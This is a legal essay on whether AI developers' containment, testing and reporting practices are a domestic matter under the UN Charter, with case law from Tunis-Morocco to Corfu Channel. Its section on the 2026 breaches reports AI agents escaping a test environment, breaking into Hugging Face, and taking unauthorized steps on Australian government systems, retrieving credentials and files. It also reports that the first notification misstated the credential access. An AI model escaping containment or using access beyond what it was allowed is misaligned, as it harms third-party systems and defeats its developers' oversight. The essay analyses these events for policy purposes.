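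Hans Kelsen, the Austrian-born legal theorist, gave intervention the broadest reading. He accepted that the word had a technical meaning elsewhere but thought that in the Charter it could cover "any activity of the Organisation". On that reading, the Assembly could not make even a general recommendation on a domestic matter. Kelsen saw that this conflicted with the articles requiring the UN to promote employment, health and human rights, but he mostly left the conflict unresolved. His one concession was that an organ deciding whether a matter is domestic may discuss and investigate it for that purpose.

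Other writers whom Gilmour places in the broad school did not go nearly as far as Kelsen. Lawrence Preuss, an American political scientist, thought the drafters intended to allow general recommendations but rule out "censorious discussions" of one state's domestic affairs. According to the 1953 commission, he also found that UN organs had come to treat intervention as involving a threat of coercion.

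In an early commentary on the Charter, Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro held that discussing a matter is not intervention, but that creating a commission of inquiry, making a recommendation or issuing a binding decision is. They argued that if Article 2(7) banned only coercion, it would apply only to enforcement measures, which the article already exempts. Their position fits the Charter better than Lauterpacht's or Kelsen's because it gives Article 2(7) a practical effect while still allowing the Assembly to debate. Under it, a government that rejects the narrow reading of intervention as coercion can still lose an argument against debate.

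A recent book by the international lawyer Marco Roscini gives host states some new support. According to Mingashang, Roscini holds that intervention under the Charter, unlike intervention under customary law, can be unlawful without being coercive. If he is right, a UN body can't defend a resolution about DeepSeek merely by pointing out that China is free to ignore it. But it doesn't follow that every non-coercive act is intervention. The host state still has to explain why a debate counts as intervention, and Goodrich and Hambro, who also rejected the coercion test, held that it doesn't.

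### Listing, debating and recommending

Much of the confusion comes from treating four acts as one. The table shows how three of these readings apply to each act, assuming the matter is domestic.

| Act | Lauterpacht | Goodrich and Hambro | Kelsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing an item | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed to settle whether the matter is domestic |
| Debating its substance | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
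| Recommending action to all states | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Recommending action to one named state | Allowed unless enforcement is likely to follow | Barred | Barred |

Listing a matter on the agenda is the hardest act to challenge as intervention, because members can't decide whether the matter is domestic without hearing what it is. A host state that objects has to argue that the matter is domestic and that debating it would be intervention, so there is no point in listing it. By making that argument, the state is already discussing whether the body is competent to consider the matter.

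Whether a debate on substance counts as intervention depends largely on its subject. Preuss would have allowed delegates to discuss how unreleased models in general could escape from test environments. He would probably have called it censorious if they condemned the United States for failing to control OpenAI, but Lauterpacht would have allowed it.

Nearly all the commentators accept recommendations to all states on a problem they share. Quincy Wright, an American scholar of the narrow school, also accepted resolutions addressed to every member of a class, such as the states that then administered colonies, as long as the resolutions proposed no action against a particular state. By analogy, the Assembly could urge all states that host frontier AI developers to require secure test environments. Everyone would know which two countries the resolution was mainly aimed at, although it would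 not name them.

The host state's objection is strongest when a resolution names that state alone and directs it to change a domestic policy. Wright himself thought the UN could not criticize a particular state except over its international obligations.

### South Africa's objections

In June 1946, India complained to the UN General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin, citing the Charter's human rights provisions and two agreements the countries had made in 1927 and 1932. South Africa did not formally oppose putting the complaint on the agenda. Its prime minister, Jan Smuts, later objected in committee that the matter was domestic and proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion. The Assembly declined. That December it resolved, by 32 votes to 15 with 7 abstentions, that South Africa should treat Indians in line with the agreements and the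 Charter.

South Africa only gradually extended its objection to cover placing items on the agenda. In 1948 its delegate, Eric Louw, suggested that listing an item amounted to deciding that the Assembly was competent to consider it. Evatt, by then president of the Assembly, assured him that he could still raise the question of competence in committee, and Louw allowed the item onto the agenda. The Assembly took up the treatment of Indians in South Africa at sixteen of its first seventeen sessions.

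In 1952 thirteen states asked the Assembly to consider apartheid as a whole, and South Africa opposed listing the item. On 17 October Jooste moved that the Assembly was not competent to consider it. He warned that Article 2(7) was the only protection for small states, which had no veto. The president, Lester Pearson of Canada, ruled that members could vote on competence first. They overturned his ruling by 41 votes to 10, with 8 abstentions. Many delegates held that competence could come up only once the item was on the agenda, so South Africa lost on the order of business, not on the meaning of Article 2(7). The Assembly then listed the item by 45 votes to 6, with 8 abstentions. Australia, Britain, Colombia, France and New Zealand voted with South Africa.

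Several members of the majority declined to endorse any theory. The Brazilian delegate said his vote did not prejudge whether the Assembly could make recommendations. China's delegate, who represented the Nationalist government in Taipei, thought the Assembly might be competent only "to a certain degree". These governments' votes to hear the case are compatible with Goodrich and Hambro's view and even, for a preliminary debate, with Kelsen's concession.

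The direct votes on competence came later, on two South African motions. The committee that took up the item rejected one by 45 votes to 6, and the full Assembly rejected the other by 43 to 6. On 5 December the Assembly voted 35 to 1, with 23 abstentions, to set up a three-member commission to study the racial situation in South Africa. The United States, which had voted to list the item, abstained, as did France and Britain, which had opposed listing it. Compared with the vote on listing, support had fallen by ten votes and abstentions had nearly tripled. Many governments evidently thought that listing the subject and investigating it raised different questions.

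The Assembly also adopted a Scandinavian text that set out general principles for multiracial societies without naming South Africa. According to Gilmour, Belgium agreed with the ideas but abstained because submitting the text during a debate on apartheid had given it a concrete target. South Africa called it an implied condemnation and therefore intervention. A general resolution on AI testing would invite the same complaint if it were adopted straight after a debate about one company's accident.

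South Africa treated the decisions as void. It refused to recognize the commission and denied a visa to its chairman, Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile, arguing that admitting him would tacitly set aside Article 2(7). The objection kept the commission out of the country, but the commission still carried out its inquiry from Geneva, using South African laws, politicians' speeches and six witnesses, and delivered its report in October 1953.

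### Franco's Spain and Algeria

The Assembly went further against Spain, which was not yet a member. In December 1946 it recommended barring General Franco's government from UN agencies and urged members to recall their ambassadors from Madrid. The vote was 34 to 6, with 13 abstentions. Several delegations pointed out that a country's form of government is clearly a domestic matter. The majority answered that Franco had come to power with the help of the Axis states and that his government endangered friendly relations between nations.

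By November 1950 the Cold War had made Spain useful to the West, and the majority in the Assembly had shifted. The Assembly withdrew the diplomatic recommendation by 38 votes to 10, with 12 abstentions, although Franco was still in power and Article 2(7) had not changed.

France maintained that Algeria was part of its own territory and that the war there was an internal affair. In September 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 28 to 27, with 5 abstentions, to put the question on its agenda. The French delegation walked out, and returned after the Assembly agreed in November to drop the item for that session. French pressure delayed the question by about a year, but it came back in 1956. In 1957 Egypt's delegate argued that listing the question, discussing it or making a recommendation could not amount to intervention in France's affairs. In December 1960 the Assembly recognized the Algerian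 people's right to self-determination. France's objection to discussing Algeria is somewhat at odds with its decision to call the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI in 2026.

### What the votes prove

The 1953 commission concluded that most member states read "intervene" narrowly, as dictatorial interference. Gilmour disagreed after reading the speeches. In the Assembly's substantive debates, he counted twenty-three states that had at some point argued that the UN had no competence over a matter because it was domestic. Only eight, including India, Indonesia and the Philippines, had defended the narrow reading with any conviction, and he had doubts about some of those.

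Both findings can be true, because the commission's claim fits the votes, while Gilmour counted the reasons for them. A government could vote to debate apartheid because it considered debate harmless, because it considered apartheid an international matter, or because it wanted to hear the arguments before deciding. Only the first reason supports the narrow reading.

States also changed their positions to suit their interests. In 1949 India urged the Security Council to drop from its agenda the question of Hyderabad, a princely state that India had absorbed by force, arguing that repeated debates inflamed feeling inside the country. Jooste quoted this argument back at India three years later. Egypt defended the narrow reading over Algeria but had invoked Article 2(7) when it faced a possible UN investigation of trade union rights. Greece challenged the Assembly's competence over apartheid,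 then relied on Lauterpacht when it wanted a debate on Cyprus. The Soviet Union voted to put apartheid on the agenda but denied the UN's competence over Hungary.

This record is uneven as evidence of law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice helps to interpret a treaty when it establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. A vote of 45 to 6, in which some of the 45 reserved their position, does not establish such an agreement. States that later changed their positions also did not always do so because they had changed their reading of "intervene". When Britain stopped opposing resolutions on apartheid in 1961, it said the case had become so exceptional as to be *sui generis*, or in a class of its own. It did not concede that the Assembly was free to discuss any domestic matter.

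But the practice does establish who decides, because UN organs have consistently ruled on their own competence and have not accepted that a state's objection settles the question. The 1953 commission found that even Kelsen agreed on this point. An outvoted state cannot appeal an agenda decision to the International Court, because only states, not UN organs, can be parties to cases there. A host state's objection is therefore an argument to the other members, who may reject it for good or bad reasons.

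### The Court's answer in 1950

The International Court considered a closely related question in its advisory opinion *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania*. In 1949 the Assembly had debated the trials of church leaders in Bulgaria and Hungary. Western governments said the trials violated the human rights clauses of the peace treaties signed after the Second World War. Those treaties provided for commissions to settle disputes, but Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint their members. The Assembly asked the Court whether they had to. Critics objected that the Assembly was intervening in domestic affairs and that the Court would be doing the same if it answered.

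In March 1950 the Court rejected the objection without defining "intervene". It had been asked only how the treaties' procedures for settling disputes worked, not whether the trials violated human rights, and it held that interpreting a treaty for that purpose could not be an essentially domestic matter. The Court also held that no state could prevent it from giving an opinion that the UN wanted, because such opinions do not bind states.

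The opinion gives only limited support for free debate. The case depended on treaties that the three governments had accepted, while no treaty deals specifically with how a company contains its unreleased models. The Court also approved a request for legal advice, not a debate on the merits of the trials. Still, under the opinion, a host state could not veto an Assembly request for advice on its legal duties.

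The three governments still blocked the commissions by refusing to appoint members. The Court found that they were obliged to make the appointments, but they continued to refuse. In July 1950 it held that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint a third member to a commission that lacked one side's representative, so the commissions never met.

### The exception for enforcement under Chapter VII

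The exception at the end of Article 2(7) is narrower than the one the sponsoring powers first proposed, which would have covered the Security Council's whole enforcement role. Evatt feared that an aggressor could create a crisis over another country's domestic policy and then get the Council to recommend concessions to end it. An Australian amendment therefore limited the exception to enforcement measures.

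Kelsen pointed out that, taken literally, the clause would let the Council impose sanctions over a domestic matter but not first investigate the matter or determine that it threatened the peace, because neither step is an enforcement measure. He concluded that the exception had to cover the application of Chapter VII as a whole. The difficulty has rarely arisen in practice because, as Gilmour notes, hardly anyone still calls a matter essentially domestic once it threatens international peace.

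Governments disagree about what counts as a threat to peace. Jooste argued that only a danger to another state's territory or political independence qualified, and that South Africa's internal laws created none. An Indian delegate answered that grave abuses inside a country could have repercussions outside it and endanger peace. In November 1977, after a quarter-century of debates that South Africa had called illegal, the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on the country under Chapter VII.

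An AI model that attacked another country's power grid would fit Jooste's strict test better than apartheid did. The obstacle to Security Council action would again be an American or Chinese veto. A country that hosted a frontier developer but had no veto could not count on that protection.

### The separate rule between states

States also owe one another a duty not to intervene, and governments often cite it as though it were Article 2(7). The fullest statement of this duty is in General Assembly resolution 2625 of 1970, on friendly relations. It denies any state or group of states the right to intervene in another state's internal or external affairs, and condemns economic and political measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights.

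In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court used the resolution as evidence of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. To be unlawful, the Court said, an intervention must bear on choices that a state may make freely, and it must use coercion. The Court found that the American government's support for armed rebels in Nicaragua met both conditions. It also found that the government did not breach the customary rule by stopping economic aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposing a trade embargo.

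If a trade embargo can fall short of intervention, a speech surely does too. Australia does not intervene in American affairs by criticizing OpenAI's security or by asking the Assembly to discuss it. Article 2(7) governs the Assembly's decision to list the item, because that decision is an act of the UN. This matters because, under Roscini's distinction, a host state may not have to prove coercion when it complains about the UN, but must do so when it complains about another government.

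A later Assembly declaration, resolution 36/103 of 1981, is more useful to an objecting state because it includes a duty to abstain from defamatory campaigns and hostile propaganda meant to interfere in another state's affairs. But the United States voted against it, as did most Western governments, and would find it awkward to rely on now. The duty also would not cover an accurate account of an accident, because that is not defamatory.

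Outside the UN, only the rule against intervention between states applies. If Britain proposed a paragraph on AI developers' internal testing during its G20 presidency, the United States would have to show coercion to invoke that rule. It would not need the rule, though, because it could withhold its agreement to the text.

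## Whether safety practices inside a company are a domestic matter

A host state that relies on Article 2(7) of the UN Charter has to show that the matter is "essentially" within its domestic jurisdiction. Lawyers usually test this by asking whether international law limits the state's freedom to decide the matter, an approach that dates from a dispute over nationality in Tunisia and Morocco. OpenAI's laboratories are in the United States and operate under American law, but that can't settle the question. The same is true of American prisons, and the United States has accepted treaty obligations about how it treats prisoners.

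### The Tunis and Morocco test

In November 1921, decrees in Tunisia and the French zone of Morocco, both French protectorates, gave French nationality to many people who were born there and had a parent born there. Some were British subjects, who now faced French military service. Britain proposed arbitration and France refused, so in August 1922 Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France replied that nationality was a domestic matter under Article 15(8) of the Covenant. As Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* recounts, both governments then asked the Council to refer the preliminary question of whether the dispute was a domestic matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

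In February 1923, the judges held in *Advisory Opinion No. 4* that whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question" that "depends upon the development of international relations". Nationality was in principle a domestic matter at the time, but a state could limit its freedom over nationality by making promises to other states. Britain relied on several treaties, and France disputed what they meant. The Court found that the treaties had a real bearing on the dispute, which was enough to take it out of France's exclusive control. The Court did not decide who was right about the treaties or about nationality, and the two governments settled later that year.

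The complaining state therefore faces a fairly low threshold. It has to point to a rule that plausibly governs the matter, and merely mentioning a treaty is not enough, but it does not have to prove that the host state broke the rule.

But the opinion also helps host states. The judges said that a matter can "very closely concern the interests of more than one State" and still be domestic, as long as international law does not regulate it.

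Most international lawyers have kept the 1923 test. The Institute of International Law, a private association of leading jurists, resolved in 1954 that the reserved domain covers activities in which international law does not bind the state, and that its extent changes as the law develops. A host state could also object, with some historical support, that the Charter's drafters abandoned the test when they dropped the words "by international law". But without a legal test the other members would decide by political judgment alone, which could leave the host state worse off.

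### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

No treaty regulates how a developer contains an unreleased model, so any obligation has to come mainly from customary law. The best candidate is the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. A state can meet this standard, which lawyers call due diligence, even if it fails to prevent an accident.

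The duty's most famous early case involved a private company. A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulfur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1935 to let a tribunal decide the dispute. In its final award in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear. It then set operating rules for the smelter, which limited emissions and required instruments to record them. International law has hardly ever reached further into a company's operations, and the tribunal could set these rules only because Canada had consented in the treaty.

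The International Court stated a wider duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. It said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

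Two less quoted parts of the judgment bear on AI companies. The Court said that a state can be asked to explain a harmful act that took place on its territory, and that it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may have to give some account of how it used its own means of inquiry. But the harmed state may not enter that territory without permission to collect evidence. The Court found that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when it sent minesweepers into Albanian waters for this purpose.

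In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court said that reasonable care over private activity requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor private operators. The judges were interpreting a treaty about a shared river, but they added that general international law requires an environmental assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border.

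The Court extended this reasoning to climate change in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It held unanimously that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system, and that the standard of care is stringent. Emissions come largely from companies and households. The Court said that a state can be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. In that case, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, not for the private actors' conduct.

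A state therefore cannot defend itself against a claim under this duty by saying that it does not run OpenAI. But the Trail and pulp mills cases concerned physical damage to the environment, and the 2025 opinion on climate change deals with nothing else, so applying the duty to AI agents means arguing by analogy.

### Whether the duty reaches software

The UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". They might therefore apply if an AI agent accidentally shut down a foreign hospital's power supply, but not if it only copied files from a foreign server.

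*Corfu Channel* is the better starting point for software because its rule protects other states' rights, not just their land and air. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The group called this a voluntary norm, and governments have disagreed since then about whether a binding rule also requires it.

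France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Finland and Norway are among the states that have said publicly that due diligence binds states in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice or sense of legal obligation that would make due diligence a general duty in international law. Britain and Israel also deny that states have established such a rule for cyberspace, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced. China takes a position closer to the supporters' in its paper on sovereignty in cyberspace, writing that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for activities that undermine other states' security or interests.

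These legal positions only partly match the politics of 2026. Finland and Norway launched the declaration on controlling frontier models, and their legal views support it. Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing, but Britain has rejected the most obvious legal basis for making that argument to the United States.

Even supporters of a due diligence duty usually describe it as limited. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center, treats the duty as binding, but only when a state knows about the harmful operation and the consequences for the other state are serious. Its experts did not think a state had to monitor its networks in advance. On that reading, a state must stop an intrusion that is under way, much as Albania had to warn ships about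 mines already in the water. Climate law goes further and obliges states to regulate before harm occurs. Most of what developers do to contain their models also comes before any harm, so whether the duty covers those practices depends largely on which version applies.

### The two breaches of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarized in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI said the breach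 had not affected its own customers' data.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It published an account on July 16, when it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent ran on, as Willison records. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day, according to Avcioglu, and went public on July 21. OpenAI (2026) later updated its announcement to disclose that its models had also got into a few accounts at other online services, and that two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behavior. The technical report followed on August 26.

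The Australian breach happened earlier but became public later. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for the national health insurance program. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement. OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it took unauthorized steps, retrieving internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics and writing files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

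In its review, OpenAI also found activity at three other Australian bodies: a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These cases were less serious. At the institute, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already.

OpenAI discovered all this only because the Hugging Face breach had led it to review earlier tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. Twenty-nine days later, on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff noticed the email the following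 afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI wrote in that email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on September 23. About a week earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, with six examples. The Australian case was not among them, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* OpenAI apologized on September 28, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for the breaches and for its response to them.

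Australia has so far responded mainly through its own law. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese announced that reporting would become mandatory, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he also promised a regulator to oversee security controls both while companies develop AI systems and after release. The legislation is due in 2027.

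### Containment, reporting, testing and model weights

The case for international concern is strongest for the safeguards on models that a company uses internally. A model that OpenAI never intended to release has already had a cross-border effect, so a host state can no longer argue that a model is of no concern to other states until it is released.

Whether an obligation exists is less certain. The United States probably did not violate one in June. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in August, so the American government can hardly have known about it while it was happening, and the loss of some internal files and aggregate statistics falls short of the serious harm that most versions of the duty require. But the 1923 test requires only that a rule plausibly govern the matter, and a duty that France, Germany and Japan regard as binding is at least plausible. The American government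 also now knows that agents can escape from a developer's tests and reach foreign government systems, so if the next escape does serious damage, it will struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

The case for discussing incident reporting internationally is nearly as strong, because of Albania's duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case. If a host state knows that an AI agent from one of its companies is running uncontrolled in another country's systems and could do serious harm there, it has a good legal reason to tell that country. The 2001 draft articles contain a similar duty for emergencies, though again only for physical harm, and after Chernobyl states included a duty to notify in a treaty on nuclear accidents.

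The duty falls on the state, but the state can't pass on a warning that the company with the information never gives it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome laws requiring it. Under the *Pulp Mills* reasoning, reasonable care might include requiring companies to report to their own government, though no court has yet said this about software.

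Whether testing before release is a domestic matter depends on what the company is testing for. If it is testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, states already have relevant obligations. The conventions that ban these weapons, which the United States and China have both joined, require each party to prevent prohibited activities on its territory. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 also requires all UN members to have laws against helping private groups acquire such weapons. None of these texts mentions AI models, and each government can choose how to comply, so a government could argue that criminal law and controls on dangerous materials are enough. But that would be an argument about what its international obligations require, and the Court in 1923 treated this kind of argument as an international matter.

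The position is different when the company tests whether a model gives biased answers or bad legal advice. A poor product may harm users abroad, but their own governments can regulate what companies sell there. Foreign governments have a political concern about most such tests, but they can't point to a legal obligation unless they can invoke a human rights treaty.

Host states have their strongest sovereignty argument on the protection of model weights. The theft of a model harms its developer first and the host state's security next. Other countries are harmed only if the thief, or someone the thief supplies, later uses the model against them. That risk is real, particularly if the model has dangerous skills in biology or hacking. No international rule specifies how well a state must make its companies protect their software, so a foreign government that raises the subject is for now expressing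 a political concern. It may also be asking about secrets that its own intelligence service wants.

### The host state's reply

A lawyer for the host state would begin with the passage in the 1923 opinion about matters that closely concern other states but remain domestic. The lawyer would argue that a policy's effects abroad do not by themselves create an international obligation. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, governments that have borrowed in dollars pay more, and some fall into crisis. American farm subsidies lower the prices that African farmers receive. If effects alone made a matter international, hardly any economic policy of a large country would remain domestic, and Article 2(7) would protect only states too small to affect others.

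This is correct, and supporters of the common-concern view weaken their case when they argue from effects alone. But higher interest rates, like the trade embargo in *Nicaragua*, hurt a country through markets and do not infringe any right it has under general international law. Getting into a government's computers without permission, as in the Australian breach, is closer to sending fumes or mines across a border, because it directly harms something that the other state is entitled to control. Many governments believe that a state violates another's sovereignty when it does this deliberately. A company's accident is not an act of the state, but it can raise the question of whether the state took care to prevent it.

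The reply also argues that international review would be disproportionate. Even if the United States did owe Australia something, Australia needed only a prompt and accurate warning so that it could close the hole and check its systems, not a discussion in New York of how OpenAI designs its test environments. One incident calls for notification, and the host state can support better notification without accepting any review of a company's methods. Australia's own conduct lends this some support. The *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, issued by the prime minister's department (PM&C), state that the government was already working with others toward common global standards for reporting safety incidents, but they do not mention international review of developers' methods.

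The facts weaken this argument. OpenAI's own review found activity at four Australian bodies in addition to the breach at Hugging Face, so "one incident" understates the problem. A notice also helps only if it is accurate, and the first email to Services Australia did not match what OpenAI later published about credentials. The recipient of such a notice has good reason to ask how the company knows what its model did. If a duty to prevent accidents applies, a warning after an accident cannot satisfy it.

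The host state can still fairly argue that the duty to prevent harm belongs to the state and concerns the state's own conduct, including whether it has suitable rules, whether it enforces them, and what it did once it knew of a danger. Other governments can fairly ask the US government whether American law requires developers to contain agents during testing, but it is harder to derive a right to see OpenAI's network diagrams from that duty. The law supports international discussion of how host states supervise their companies much better than it supports scrutiny of a particular company.

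A host state that insists on domestic jurisdiction may also dislike the alternative, because countries that cannot raise a developer's practices internationally can still regulate companies that do business on their territory. Australia's planned regulator, for example, would look at how models are developed as well as how they behave. The United States would then face several foreign regulators, each with its own demands on American developers.

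### Voluntary pledges

Developers and governments have also made promises about these practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek. They promised to assess their models' risks, including before release, to protect unreleased weights, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they set. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China, agreed to work together to identify when a model's risks become severe.

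None of this created an obligation under international law. A company cannot bind its government, and the ministers did not write their statement as a treaty. A state can bind itself by a public promise, as when the International Court in 1974 held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and the Seoul commitments are explicitly voluntary. Where information is too sensitive to publish, the companies promised to share more of it with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", but they made no such promise to foreign governments as a group. This fits the view that safety practices are a national matter.

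The pledges may still matter indirectly, as evidence of what reasonable care involves. The Court accepted in its climate opinion that non-binding standards can help show how much diligence states owe. If the leading companies have all said that a careful developer tests its models and secures their weights, and governments have welcomed this, a host state that requires neither will find it harder to claim that nobody knew what care involved. This argument works only if a duty of care already exists, because a voluntary standard can help define a legal duty but can't create one. Governments and companies also sign such texts partly because they are not binding, so if foreign lawyers start using them to measure legal fault, the next pledges will probably be vaguer.

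## Who decides what goes on an agenda, forum by forum

The members of an international body decide its agenda under its own rules, so it can take up a developer's practices without first settling these legal questions. A contested item needs nine of the fifteen members' votes in the Security Council, and more votes for than against in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. The country chairing the G20 largely chooses its subjects, but the G20 does not vote, so one government can block an agreed text.

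### Getting an item past the Security Council

The president of the UN Security Council must call a meeting if any member requests one, under rule 2 of the *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946). Rule 3 covers disputes and dangerous situations that other countries bring to the Council's attention, so Australia, which has no seat, could also ask for a meeting.

The presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The president approves the draft agenda and can hold a meeting on a subject it chooses, as France did with frontier AI in September 2026. It has much less power to keep a subject out. The United States presided in March 2026 and China in May, and under the rules neither could have refused another member's request for a meeting.

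The UN Security Council begins every formal meeting by adopting its agenda. Usually nobody objects and the president declares it adopted. If a member objects, the Council votes. The vote is procedural, so nine votes in favor are enough and no permanent member can veto it.

Sievers and Daws's *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* counts 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them on adopting the agenda. Four of the 19 were Russian protests on other subjects, and everyone voted in favor. Of the other fifteen, ten succeeded and five failed. China or Russia had objected in all ten successful cases but could not stop the meetings.

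The United States voted in favor of all ten, however, and in those 25 years the Council never adopted an agenda that Washington opposed. The record therefore shows that a permanent member can lose such a vote, but not that the United States would. The closest it came to losing one was in 1992, when the Council voted four times to let the Palestinian observer take part in a meeting. Each time, according to Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, ten members voted in favor, the United States alone voted against, and Belgium, France, Hungary and Britain abstained.

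Myanmar was one of the ten successful cases. In September 2006 the American ambassador, John Bolton, wrote to the Council that the deteriorating situation there was likely to endanger international peace. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, answered that neither Myanmar's neighbors nor most Asian countries saw any threat to the region (UN News, *Divided UN Security Council agrees to focus on situation in Myanmar*, 2006). According to a United Nations press release, he also warned that if human rights problems were enough, any country with similar problems could end up on the agenda. Ten members voted to list Myanmar. China, Russia, Qatar and the Republic of the Congo voted against, and Tanzania abstained.

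In December 2014, ten members of the UN Security Council asked for a meeting on human rights in North Korea. According to Rappler, China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said the Council was not the place to discuss human rights and that doing so would hinder efforts to rid the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. The Council voted 11 to 2 to take up the subject, with China and Russia opposed and Chad and Nigeria abstaining.

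By custom, once the Council had voted to put an item on its agenda, members did not contest it again. China broke this custom in 2015, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, and objected again in 2016 and 2017. It lost all three votes, but in two of them the other side got only nine votes, the minimum it needed. In December 2018 the United States dropped its plan for another meeting because it could not get nine votes. Five of the ten elected members leave the Council every year, so a state that loses one vote can try again after the membership changes.

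Seven of the Security Council's fifteen members can keep an item off the agenda by not voting for it. Abstentions therefore help an objecting state as much as votes against, and it does not have to convince anyone that it is right. In March 2024, Russia wanted a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody voted against the agenda, but twelve members abstained and only three voted in favor, so the meeting did not go ahead.

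The same voting rule applies to speakers. In 2020 Russia, which was then chairing, invited José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, to speak about Syria. Six Western members voted against him, six others abstained, and he did not speak. A host state that could not prevent a meeting could use such a vote to exclude an awkward witness, such as a former employee of the company under discussion.

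### Objections over Tunisia and Northern Ireland

Article 2(7) has helped to keep several matters off the Security Council's agenda. In April 1952 eleven Asian and Arab states asked the Council to take up Tunisia, then a French protectorate. The United Nations' *Article 35* records that some members stressed the limits Article 2(7) puts on the Council. The item needed seven votes and got five, with two against and four abstentions. The Council also refused to put Morocco on its agenda in 1953 and Algeria in 1956, after France raised similar objections.

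Britain used the same argument over Northern Ireland, and its diplomats left an account of how they succeeded. In August 1969, after Britain sent in troops in response to riots in Londonderry and Belfast, the Irish government asked the UN Security Council for a peacekeeping force there. The Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Third Meeting* (1969) records the August 20 debate in full. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, objected that Northern Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and that Article 2(7) overrode any member's right to bring the situation to the Council. He added that a public debate would inflame feelings.

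Finland then proposed that the Council hear the Irish foreign minister, Patrick Hillery, before deciding on the agenda, and Caradon agreed. Hillery in effect gave a full speech on the substance. He described the riots, denied that Britain had any right to rule the territory, and recalled that the UN discussed apartheid every year despite South Africa's protests. He said Britain itself had asked the Council in 1964 to deal with tension between communities inside Cyprus. He also quoted the British foreign secretary, who had told the General Assembly a year earlier that no country could call its citizens' human rights an exclusively domestic matter.

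When he and Caradon had finished, Zambia moved to adjourn, nobody objected, and the Council went home without adopting its agenda.

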